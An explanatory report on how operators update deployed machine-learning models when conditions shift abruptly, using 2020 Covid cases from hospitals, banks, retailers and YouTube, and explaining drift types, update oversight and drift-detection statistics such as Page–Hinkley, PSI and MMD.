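# Updating deployed AI models when conditions change suddenly, and keeping track of what each update changed

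## Deployed models, sudden change and what oversight of an update means

A deployed machine-learning model is a program that people or other software rely on in daily work to turn facts about a case into a prediction, a score or text. Banks use such models to decide on loans, hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse, and shops use them to order stock. Several companies sell access to language models that answer questions and write code. Developers build all of these models from past records, and a model works as long as the present resembles those records. When it no longer does, the operator usually has to change something, and the change can introduce new errors or remove a protection that the old version had. Oversight of updates is the practice of keeping track of such changes and deciding who may make them. It is hardest when the world changes abruptly, as in March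 2020, because the old model keeps failing while developers test its replacement.

### How a model enters service

For example, a bank that lends to households might record a set of inputs, X (the applicant's income, job status, debts and payment history), for each past loan, along with an outcome, Y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted within a year and 0 otherwise. The bank fits a model by choosing a function whose output is as close as possible to P(Y|X), the probability of default among applicants with those inputs. It then picks a cut-off, say 8 percent, and declines anyone whose estimated probability of default is above it.

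Before the bank uses the model on real applicants, someone validates it, which means testing whether it is fit for its stated use. Ideally, the testers are independent of the developers. The stated use matters because good results on credit-card applicants are weak evidence of how the model will perform on mortgages, and good results on loans from 2018 hold for later years only if borrowers keep behaving as they did then. Large US banks validate models under supervisory guidance, currently the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a text from 2011.

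A safeguard is a behaviour, limit or check meant to prevent harm. In a language model, it may be a refusal to help build a weapon. In a hospital, it may be the threshold at which an alert sounds. Our bank might send every application that scores between 6 and 10 percent to a loan officer. That rule is not part of the fitted function, but it depends on the function's scores. The officers get a manageable number of applications only while the distribution of scores stays roughly the same.

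Once the model is live, the bank sees each applicant's X immediately but learns Y up to a year later. This label delay causes much of the difficulty described below.

### What can change in the data

Drift is any change over time, sudden or gradual, in the data a model receives. A regime shift is a sudden, lasting change in the conditions that produce those data, so that past data no longer describe the present. The term doesn't specify which part of the data changed, which an operator also needs to know because the remedies differ.

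The usual way to separate the parts is to split the joint probability of inputs and outcomes:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, uses "concept drift" for any change in the left-hand side, but notes that other researchers use the term for only one kind of change. The narrower sense is more useful in practice, as a lockdown shows.

Suppose the government closes restaurants and hotels, and the share of loan applicants without work jumps from 4 percent to 15. If jobless applicants still default at the same rate as before, this is *covariate shift*, meaning that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The relation the model learned still holds, but the model learned it from few jobless people. Its estimates for them are therefore rough, and the bank now applies them to a much larger part of its business.

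*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X) itself, so that an applicant with the same recorded details has a different chance of default. *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* (Dettling and Lambie-Hanson, 2021) found that in the United States in 2020, late payments on mortgages and car loans fell while unemployment soared, whereas both had risen in the Great Recession. Income support was one reason. For a time, most unemployed workers received more in benefits than they had earned in wages, while benefits in a typical recession replace about 40 percent of wages. Models that predicted default from job loss therefore overestimated the risk. In *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*, deRitis (2020) described credit teams across the country refitting their models with other measures of income.

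A second reason was that federal law let many homeowners pause their payments and barred lenders from reporting a paused loan as delinquent if the borrower had been up to date when the pause began. People who paid nothing could therefore be recorded as "current". When Dettling and Lambie-Hanson counted late and paused loans together, the total followed unemployment closely. So part of the change in P(Y|X) was a change in what Y meant. If a bank had refitted its model on the outcomes of 2020, the model would have estimated that unemployment barely raised the risk of delinquency, which was true only while the programmes lasted.

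The *frequency of outcomes* can shift as well. Here P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed: more borrowers default, but the defaulters look like defaulters of earlier years, and the same goes for those who repay. *Prior probability shift* is the technical name, and it has a cheap remedy. As *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, Bayes' theorem converts the old predictions into new ones without any refitting. For a yes-or-no outcome whose overall rate moves from π to π′:

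new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

If defaults rise from 5 to 10 percent of all loans, an applicant with an old score of 10 percent gets a new score of 19 percent. P(Y|X) has changed here too, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes explicit, but one factor corrects for the change for every applicant. To apply it, the bank must know the new default rate and believe that defaulters still have the same characteristics as before. In a lockdown it may have no grounds for either, since the people in trouble are now waiters with clean records.

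*Data corruption* is a fault in the data feed that looks like drift. P(X) as the bank records it changes, even though the applicants have not. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), documented a case at the credit bureau Equifax. On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores, and some date-dependent inputs, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, began to use a fixed date instead of the current one. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low before Equifax fixed the fault about three weeks later. Equifax (2022) stressed that most scores had not changed and said that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more. A lender buying these scores would have seen some applicants appear riskier overnight, much as they might in a recession. The right response was to fix the feed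 and exclude data from those three weeks from any training set.

Real events do not fit neatly into these types, and a lockdown can produce all of them in the same month. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives slowly rising wages as an example of covariate shift and a sudden economic change as an example of concept shift. But if a model based on income fails because a given wage buys less than it used to, the relation between income and the outcome has changed as well as the inputs.

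### Kinds of update, from lightest to heaviest

The operator's possible responses differ greatly in how much of the system they change. The right-hand column below is written as if conditions had stayed the same, but in a regime shift they have changed. Old test results can stop being valid because someone changed the model or because the population it is used on changed, and an operator who decides to wait still faces the second problem in full.

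| Update | In the loan model | Earlier test results that can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay: a manual correction to the output | Staff add 3 points to the score of every restaurant worker | Those on the model itself, but none on the corrected scores |
| Threshold change | The cut-off moves from 8 to 5 percent | Accuracy of the scores, but not approval or error rates |
| Recalibration: adjusting scores to match observed frequencies | A curve maps old scores to current default rates | The ranking of applicants, if the curve always rises |
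| Retraining on a recent window | The same method refits on the last six months | Checks of the design and the code |
| New features or a new objective | The bank adds benefit income as an input, or fits for profit instead of default | Checks of the inputs that stayed |
| Replacement by a vendor's new version | A supplier swaps its score for a successor | Only what the supplier can document |

An update's weight in this sense is a poor guide to its effect. Moving a cut-off takes a minute and can turn away thousands of people, while a full refit may leave nearly every decision unchanged. The cause of the change in conditions should determine the choice of update. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021) give hospitals a checklist along these lines. They recommend recalibrating when a disease becomes more or less common,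 retraining after a new treatment arrives, and expecting to retrain or redesign when doctors redefine a diagnosis. For an unexpected shock they leave the remedy open, but their options include switching the model off for a while, as the University of Michigan's hospital did with a sepsis alert in April 2020.

A language-model product combines a fitted model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation), classifiers that screen what goes in and out, a store of documents to search, and routing rules that decide which of several models answers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the surrounding system, and both from differences between a company's chatbot and the interface it sells to programmers. An edit to the system prompt is as quick as an overlay and can reach every user. Replacing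 the model, the heaviest update in the table, can also go unnoticed, because customers may not have to do anything. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat", which customers write into their own software, unchanged for nineteen months while it put ten documented releases behind it.

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) gives a fuller vocabulary, describing 48 techniques by six properties: what changes in the system, the goal, the data required, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects, and the type of model. Duration is the most useful of these in an emergency. It separates scheduled lasting changes, which a developer can specify and test for in advance, from "ad-hoc permanent" ones, which are unplanned changes to a model's parameters after a sudden drift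 or a newly found weakness. It also includes a class for production system prompts, which don't change the model's parameters but persist across sessions, so editing one counts as a change to the system.

The scheme has two gaps that matter here. First, a new training objective does not show up under "what changes". Refitting the loan model for profit and refitting it for default are both parameter updates, and the difference appears only under goal and data, and in separate training records. Second, Afdideh and colleagues deliberately leave out output filters, post-processing rules and human review because, they say, these do not modify the model. That excludes overlays, cut-offs and many safeguards.

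### Four questions about an update

Overseeing an update means being able to say what changed, why, who approved it, and which earlier test results still hold. These are harder to establish when the update is rushed.

A change log lists what a team meant to change, so it can miss unintended changes, such as the "test code" that the CFPB found Equifax had put into live use. A team under pressure is also likely to make several changes at once. If a new cut-off, an overlay and a refit all go in over the same weekend, no one can later trace a jump in refusals to any one of them. Buyers of a model may not even have a change log. Of nine language-model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, two published a list showing which dated version each general name currently stood for.

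The reason for an update is a diagnosis, and label delay makes an early diagnosis a guess. The bank can see a change in P(X) within days, but it can see a change in P(Y|X) only as borrowers default or keep paying. In April 2020 a careful bank could have written "defaults are about to rise sharply" as its reason for tightening, and it would have been wrong. Recording the reason is still worthwhile, because a later reader can use it to tell when the update is no longer needed.

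Independent validation takes time, and an emergency update by definition goes into service before validation and approval are complete. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI in US government agencies, argues that putting every change through the full procedure would freeze deployment, and would reserve formal process for "material" changes. An update is material if it substantially alters the rate of some outcome (such as how often an agency grants disability benefits), which factors drive the outputs, how different groups fare, or the basic structure of the system. This is a reasonable filter, but in practice all but the last of these tests require comparing old and new outputs, which a hurried team is tempted to skip.

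**Which earlier results still hold.** The table gives a first answer for the model, but an update can also make users' experience with it out of date. A loan officer learns over months when to trust a score and when to overrule it, but that knowledge is about the old version. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) study cases where users cannot explain why the same input now produces a different output. This can weaken human review even when nobody has changed the review step. They propose sorting a system into one of a few levels of trustworthiness and reassessing it when it falls to a lower level. In their toy example, the top level begins at an accuracy of 0.9, so a drop from 0.96 to 0.91 does not trigger reassessment. Since such a drop may still matter to the person reading the output, they add a separate threshold for telling users. They do not recommend announcing every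 change, because users would get too many notices and a doctor in acute care has no time to read them.

Outsiders often cannot confirm that the language model they are using is the version whose safety results were published. Seven of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to make this check. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in its evaluations, though some of its figures are the highest across several internal versions. One rater did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, and the scores cover what companies disclose rather than what they do internally. The obstacle does not seem to be technical, since Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. An evaluator can use the hash to check months later that the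 version in service is the one they tested.

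## What happened to deployed models in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic reached hospitals, banks and shops within the same few weeks, a rare case of many model operators facing the same sudden change. The records are uneven, because hospital researchers published counts and accuracy figures, a central bank ran a survey, and retailers mostly talked to journalists or wrote blog posts.

### A sepsis alarm in 24 hospitals

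Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best early. Many US hospitals watch for it with the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who heads the university's committee overseeing clinical AI, explains how the model works. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's hospital alerts staff at a score of 6, and many others use 5 or 6.

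In April 2020, nurses at Michigan reported more sepsis alerts than they could handle. The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later collected scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned them by the date of the first Covid case. They applied a threshold of 6 to all the scores and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

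| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

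Daily alerts rose 43 percent between the first row and the "three weeks after" row, while the number of patients fell 35 percent. The share of patients with an alert began to rise a week before the total number of alerts did, because the hospitals were emptying.

Even a model that estimates risk perfectly will alert more often if a hospital fills with sicker patients, because more of them have a chance of sepsis above 6 percent. The hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, which kept away many of the patients least likely to set off an alert. That explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but not the rise in total alerts. If the only change had been the drop of 3,525 patients, and none of them would have set off an alert, the share would have risen from 9 to 14 percent and the total would have stayed at 953. At least 410 extra alerts a day therefore occurred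 because the later patients were sicker than those of early March, the model overestimated their risk, or both.

To tell these apart, a hospital has to know how many of the patients with alerts went on to develop sepsis, which Wong and colleagues did not measure. Singh co-wrote both their study and *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which is more definite. It calls the alerts "spurious" and describes a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. This is plausible, since a Covid patient can have a high fever without a bacterial infection, but alert counts cannot confirm it.

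The decision to pause the alerts did not depend on whether they were accurate. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of resources, and that many hospitals designed their responses to alerts for bacterial sepsis. Neither publication reports how many cases staff caught late while the alerts were off, so any harm from the pause is unknown.

### What British banks reported

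In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. Of the 26 banks in the sample, about 35 percent, or roughly nine, reported harm to the performance of their models, according to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). Seventeen of the banks were British and nine were foreign banks with operations in the UK, and together they held around 88 percent of UK bank assets. The Bank left out the replies of six insurers because six were too few to represent the industry.

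Coverage is therefore good, but the answers are limited. Banks could say only whether an effect was small or large, and the Bank cautions that the results do not show how much the affected models matter to a bank's overall performance or risk.

Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) give the Bank's longer account in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*. They think the likely cause was a large change in economic conditions, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (paused payments), after which banks had to recalibrate both machine-learning and traditional models. They do not report how quickly banks did this or what it changed.

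Forbearance also makes the 35 percent figure hard to interpret. As in the United States, it could keep troubled borrowers out of the default figures, so a bank could honestly report no harm to a credit model whose estimates were already wrong. Some of the banks that reported no harm must therefore have been unable to tell yet. A bank can check a trading-risk model much sooner, against the next day's market prices.

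Even so, half the banks said machine learning had become more important to their future operations, and none said it had become less so. Smaller banks in particular made more use of outside suppliers. Bholat and colleagues warn that this makes monitoring harder, because detailed knowledge of how a bought-in model was developed stays with the seller.

### Predicting death after surgery

In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (2024), Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues in Munich measured the accuracy of a clinical prediction before and during the first wave, which the sepsis study could not do. Their models were never used on a ward, so nobody had to notice a failure or respond to it. They used software that builds and tunes models automatically to produce 269 models from data on 102,666 operations at one German university hospital between June 2014 and December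 2019. The models use what doctors know before an operation to estimate whether the patient will die in hospital. The researchers then tested all of them on patients from January to March 2020 and on patients from April and May.

The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. Its mean fell from 0.92 to 0.87. The area under the precision-recall curve fell much further, from 0.22 to 0.07. This is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over possible cut-offs, and random guessing would score about 0.01. When only one patient in a hundred dies, this second measure better reflects how useful a model is on a ward, because it falls quickly as false alarms increase. A hospital that used such a model to reserve intensive-care beds would have reserved many more of them for patients who did not need one.

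The mix of patients changed, but the death rate stayed at about 1 percent, so correcting for a new overall rate, the simple remedy for a prior probability shift, would not have helped. Emergencies rose from 18 to 23 percent of cases, and more patients had severe illnesses besides the one that brought them to surgery.

Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust in advance by giving older records less weight, training only on the last six months of 2019, or rescaling the numerical inputs. None of these prevented the fall, which isn't surprising because even the newest training records came from before the lockdown.

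The size of the drop is uncertain because the April and May test set included only 22 deaths among 2,251 operations. The study reports very small p-values, but they come from comparing each model's score before and during the pandemic, and every model was tested on the same 22 deaths. The p-values are therefore good evidence that nearly all the models did worse on those patients, but much weaker evidence of how far accuracy would have dropped with a different group.

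In a companion study from the same hospital, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) followed patients until October 2021. They trained a model on pre-pandemic data with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Its AUROC fell from 0.951 before the pandemic to 0.914 in the first wave, then rose without any update to 0.931 that summer and 0.944 in the second wave. A version retrained with first-wave records added scored 0.907 in the summer, lower than the original model. The gap was wider for a neural network, which scored 0.747 with retraining and 0.907 without it. The researchers conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early.

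The experiment supports this advice less strongly than those numbers suggest, though the advice may well be good. First-wave patients were only about 2 percent of the retraining data. The retrained neural network did worse than the original on held-out patients from the period it had learned from (0.877 against 0.942), which suggests a poor fit in general more than anything specific to the lockdown. For the gradient-boosting models, the margins of error overlap.

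### Groceries, traffic and fraud

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, sends shoppers into stores to pick up customers' orders and uses a model to predict whether each item will be in stock. Starting in mid-March 2020, customers stockpiled toilet paper, wipes, eggs and cheese, and the predictions went wrong. Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the metric engineers used to evaluate the model fell from 93 to 61 percent, and they concluded from the drop that they had to retrain it.

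They cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, refreshed the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned the model's settings. By early June the metric had recovered to about 85 percent.

Instacart's own account, *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* (2020), differs in the details. In it, chief technology officer Mark Schaaf says that the model used to look back 30 days and now looked back one week or even three days. He also says the company "doubled" the refresh rate to once an hour, which implies that it was every two hours before. The accounts may differ because the team kept changing things between interviews.

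It is impossible to say how much of the recovery came from the shorter window. In the same weeks, stores were restocking, and Instacart more than doubled the number of products the model scored, collected purchase limits from retailers, marked some items as probably out of stock and removed others from search results. Hiding items that are likely to be missing raises the share of ordered goods that shoppers find, even if the predictions are no better, because customers can no longer order those items.

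Instacart later described this as a trade-off between showing a wide selection and finding the items people order. It also acknowledged that its models adapt slowly to sudden changes because they need many new observations first. For the longer term, it introduced thresholds that determine which items customers can buy, with separate settings for different retailers, places and product categories. Staff can adjust these thresholds in a crisis while the models adapt.

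Other companies also turned to recent data. Traffic worldwide fell by up to half when lockdowns began, and Google changed its Maps models to favour traffic patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones. The food delivery company DoorDash forecasts demand to decide how many drivers it needs. Its forecasts became less accurate when restaurants closed to diners, so it retrained the models. Cai (2020) described the retraining that September in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*.

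Fraud detection had a different problem because honest customers had started to shop in ways that used to look suspicious. Featurespace supplies fraud models to banks and insurers, and its systems raised an alert at a surge in purchases of power tools or gardening supplies. According to the newsletter The Batch, which summarised reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Featurespace revised the models to treat such surges as normal. The change keeps honest customers from having their cards blocked for these purchases, but a thief with a stolen card can buy power tools too, so it may also have made fraud harder to detect. The Batch doesn't report how much fraud got through before and after the revision, which one would need to know to judge its effect.

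### YouTube removes the human check

In March 2020, YouTube had a shortage of reviewers. Normally its software flags videos that may break the rules, and reviewers decide whether to remove them. Reviewers often overrule the software, clearing millions of flagged videos in a typical quarter. On March 16, YouTube (2020) announced that it was reducing staff in its offices and would rely more on automated systems. It told creators that the software would remove some videos without human review, that some of these videos would not have broken any rule, and that appeals would take longer.

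YouTube explained its reasoning in August in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It chose to remove more material and accept more mistakes, because removing only what its remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful material online. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than in other areas, and removals in those two areas more than tripled. To limit the damage from mistakes, it mostly did not issue strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed.

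| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020), and the counts of appeals and reinstatements come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled, but on these figures they rose 87 percent.

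Wrongful removals clearly increased, but it is unclear by how much. Reinstated videos were 0.7 percent of removals in the first quarter and 1.4 percent in the second. These are minimum rates of wrongful removal, because creators appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals. The 50 percent success rate of appeals can't be applied to all 11.4 million removals either, because someone with a good case is more likely to appeal than a spammer. Spam accounted for 3.2 million of the removals, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). On the other hand, creators who lost a video but received no strike had less reason to appeal. A better estimate would require people to review a random sample of the removed videos, but YouTube lacked reviewers.

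When YouTube took people out of the decision, the outcome changed for millions of videos, even where the software's scores were the same as before. This did not require a new model. YouTube also lost some of the training data used to improve the software, because that data comes from reviewers' decisions. Tubefilter reported that YouTube was bringing back more of its reviewers by September, six months after the switch.

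### Who noticed, and what operators published

At Michigan, nurses gave the first warning, and the statistics came later. The clothing retailer Stitch Fix also relied on people. Its software recommends clothes to human stylists, who choose what to send. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reported that when customers working from home turned to leggings and yoga pants, the recommendations were out of date, so the stylists had to anticipate what customers wanted. DoorDash later argued for monitoring its models, partly because outdated ones had already hurt its business and its customers.

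Instacart is the clearest exception, because it detected the problem through a metric. Its shoppers mark every item as found or not found, so the company learns within hours or days whether a prediction was right. Hospitals and lenders don't get such quick feedback. When labels take longer to arrive, the people who work with a model may notice trouble well before any accuracy figure can show it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends that hospitals make it easy for clinicians to report concerns and that they acknowledge each report.

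Complaints are less likely to reveal a model that misses cases, though. Nurses are much less likely to notice an alarm that stays silent for a patient who needed it than one that sounds too often, and honest customers have no reason to complain about a fraud model that has become too lenient. Any model that failed this way in the spring of 2020 would have been less likely to be documented.

Operators published little about what their updates changed. YouTube disclosed the most. It announced the trade-off in advance and reported removals and appeals afterwards, but did not give error rates for each policy. Instacart described its new settings but not their effect on particular stores or products. Outsiders had to guess what Amazon had changed. The Batch reported that Amazon's recommendations seemed to favour sellers who handled their own shipping while the company's warehouses were under strain.

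None of these companies published a comparison of the old and new versions on the same cases. A food manufacturer whose products disappeared from Instacart's search results in April 2020 could not tell whether shoppers had really stopped finding them in stores or a few unusual days of data had lowered their scores.

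## Detecting a regime shift

At Michigan's hospital, nurses noticed the trouble first. A drift detector is a program that warns of such trouble automatically. It reduces the incoming data to a number and raises an alarm when the number exceeds a limit. Its quality depends on how often it raises false alarms and how long it takes to detect a real change. A lower limit shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

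Detectors differ mostly in the data they use. Some use the model's errors, which the operator cares about but can't measure until labels arrive. Others compare new inputs with earlier ones, which requires no labels. Some newer detectors try to estimate, with few or no labels, whether the model is making more errors.

### Watching the model's errors

The Page–Hinkley test grew out of a method for quality inspection that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let x_i be 1 if the model got case i wrong and 0 if it got it right. The test adds up how far the errors exceed their usual rate:

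m_t = Σ (x_i − x̄_i − δ), summed over cases 1 to t

PH_t = m_t − (the lowest value of m so far)

Here x̄_i is the average error up to case i, and δ is a tolerance that keeps small fluctuations from adding up. The alarm sounds when PH_t exceeds a chosen level. Because m falls steadily while the model does well, without subtracting its lowest value, new errors would have to offset that earlier fall before they could trigger an alarm.

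Suppose a model has been wrong on 5 percent of a long run of cases, and the error rate jumps to 15 percent. With a tolerance of 0.02, each wrong answer adds 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93 to the statistic, and each right answer subtracts 0.07. The average gain per case is 0.15 × 0.93 − 0.85 × 0.07 = 0.08. The statistic therefore reaches an alarm level of 20 after about 20 / 0.08 = 250 labelled cases, or two and a half days at 100 cases a day.

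| Alarm level | Labelled cases needed after the jump | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 60 | about a month |
| 10 | about 125 | two to three years |
| 20 | about 250 | more than a thousand years |

The last column uses a standard approximation that assumes errors are independent and the usual error rate stays at exactly 5 percent. Real errors come in clusters, so an operator should expect more false alarms than the column shows and set the level by running the test on old data from quiet periods.

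For many models, though, the label delay matters far more than the choice of level. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. If our bank waits a year to label each loan, the alarm for loans granted after the shift comes a year and two and a half days after the shift. Lowering the level from 20 to 5 would bring the alarm forward by less than two days.

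The bank can get earlier evidence from loans it granted before the shift, since those borrowers face the same shock, and from early signs such as a missed first payment. However, it has to compare loans of the same age, because a loan can default in its third month but counts as repaid only after its twelfth. The first labels for any group of loans are therefore all defaults, and a detector that counted labels as they came in would raise an alarm for every group.

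The Drift Detection Method (DDM), another common detector that uses errors, tracks the model's error rate p since the last reset and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/t), where t is the number of cases since that reset. It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest, and raises an alarm when the current p + s exceeds the stored p plus three times the stored s. Because p averages over all cases since the reset, the alarm comes later after a long period with few errors. After 1,000 cases at a 5 percent error rate, the jump to 15 percent triggers the alarm in roughly 160 further cases, but after 10,000 cases it takes about 450.

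ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and splits it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, and its remaining length roughly indicates when the change began.

Page–Hinkley works less well with a short record, because the running average x̄ rises towards the new error rate and each case adds less to the statistic. With 500 earlier cases instead of a long run, the alarm in the example takes about 360 cases. With only 200, the statistic peaks at about 16 on average and then declines, so the alarm may never sound. Operators usually reset a detector when a new version goes live, so after an emergency update the detector is least sensitive just when the hurried version might be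 failing. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) switch detection off for a short period after each new model, because its first errors alone would otherwise set off an alarm.

### Estimating the time since the last change

Page–Hinkley produces an alarm or no alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead compute a probability for every possible "run length" r, the number of steps since the last change. Each new observation x_t updates these probabilities as follows:

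1. For each possible run length, compute π, the probability of seeing x_t given only the data since that run began.
2. Multiply the run's old probability by π × (1 − H). This is the case in which nothing changed and the run grows by one step.
3. Multiply the run's old probability by π × H and add the results for all runs. This is the case in which a change has just occurred and r returns to zero.
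4. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The hazard rate H is the probability, before looking at the data, of a change at any given step. If changes come on average once every λ steps and are no more likely after a long quiet period than after a short one, then H = 1/λ. Adams and MacKay used λ = 250, about one trading year, on daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from mid-1972 to mid-1975. They marked three events on the resulting chart, including the start of the OPEC oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. This example demonstrates the method but does not include a count of false alarms or missed changes.

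The hazard rate, H, determines how much evidence is needed to signal a change. With H = 1/250, the data must be about 250 times more probable under a change at a given step than under no change for the two explanations to be equally likely. With H = 1/25, a ratio of about 25 is enough. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) uses λ as its sensitivity setting for this reason. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), Katz suggests raising the hazard rate in turbulent periods, such as a product launch or an economic shock, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet ones. A bank that raised its hazard rate in March 2020 would have got an alarm sooner, but the alarm would have been based partly on news reports as well as the bank's own data.

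The method can run on any stream, including one without labels. A hospital could apply it to the daily number of sepsis alerts.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The *population stability index* (PSI) is the usual tool in credit. The bank sorts the values of one input, or of the model's score, into bins and compares each bin's share now (a) with its share in a reference period (e):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e), summed over the bins

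Practitioners often treat a PSI above 0.2 as a warning, and Solozobov uses 0.25 for credit. In the earlier lockdown example, where joblessness among applicants jumped from 4 to 15 percent, the PSI for job status is 0.11 × ln(0.15/0.04) + (−0.11) × ln(0.85/0.96), or about 0.16, which is below both limits. Yet a simple count would have shown the change on the first day, when 15 of 100 applicants were jobless instead of the usual four. PSI measures the size of a change but does not account for sample size. With ten bins and 100 applicants, it averages about 0.1 even when nothing has changed.

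The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test* does take the number of cases into account. For each value of an input, it computes the share of old cases and the share of new cases at or below that value, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 100 old and 100 new cases, the gap must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5 percent level. With 100,000 of each, a gap of 0.006 is enough, which is too small to matter to most models. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

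Both tools look at one input at a time. If incomes and debts each keep their old distribution but high debts move to people with low incomes, neither reacts. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole cases. It uses a function k(x, y) that is large when two cases are alike:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If old and new cases come from the same distribution, an old case resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero.

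*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated a well-known benchmark that compares MMD with KS tests on image collections, using 1,000 samples. When the images and the mix of classes both changed, MMD and the KS tests always detected the change in handwritten digits and detected it about 60 percent of the time in small colour photographs. When only the mix of classes changed, MMD detected it 60 percent of the time for digits and 27 percent for photographs, while the KS variants detected it at most 27 percent of the time for digits and 13 percent for photographs.

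Larger samples make a shift easier to detect but take longer to collect. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), detection rates generally rose with the number of images per window. One test did well even with the smallest window, but the same detector's results varied with the model and the type of shift, so an operator can't simply copy a window size from another study.

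### Alarms for harmless change

Input detectors can raise an alarm within a day in cases where error detectors need a year, but a change in the inputs is only weak evidence that the model has become worse. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), practitioners rely on measures of input drift and data integrity even though these correlate only weakly with real losses in performance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that, for a model that interprets tissue images, input shifts gave an early warning but did not always mean worse performance. An indicator computed from the model's confidence in its own outputs followed the losses more directly.

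Solozobov's study shows how an input monitor behaves over a long period. Solozobov trained a simple credit model on loans that the US company Lending Club made in 2008 and compared each later year up to 2018 with that first year, using 1.37 million loans in all. The PSI of the inputs was above 0.5 in every later year, at least twice the alarm limit. By 2011 the combined alarm, which also used the model's scores and confidence, had reached "critical", where it stayed for the remaining seven years, so it could not have signalled a new shock in that time. The results list each year's default rate but not the model's accuracy, so they do not show in which years the alarm was justified.

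Solozobov then added artificial noise to three of the inputs. In the 2013 data, the noise was twice as large as each input's normal spread, but the PSI rose only from 1.89 to 1.94. The experiment had a clean copy of the 2013 data for comparison, whereas a bank in 2013 would have had only the higher number. Much of this problem comes from comparing every year with 2008. A bank that regularly updated its reference period would normally see a lower PSI, but it could miss a slow deterioration because the reference data would come to include it.

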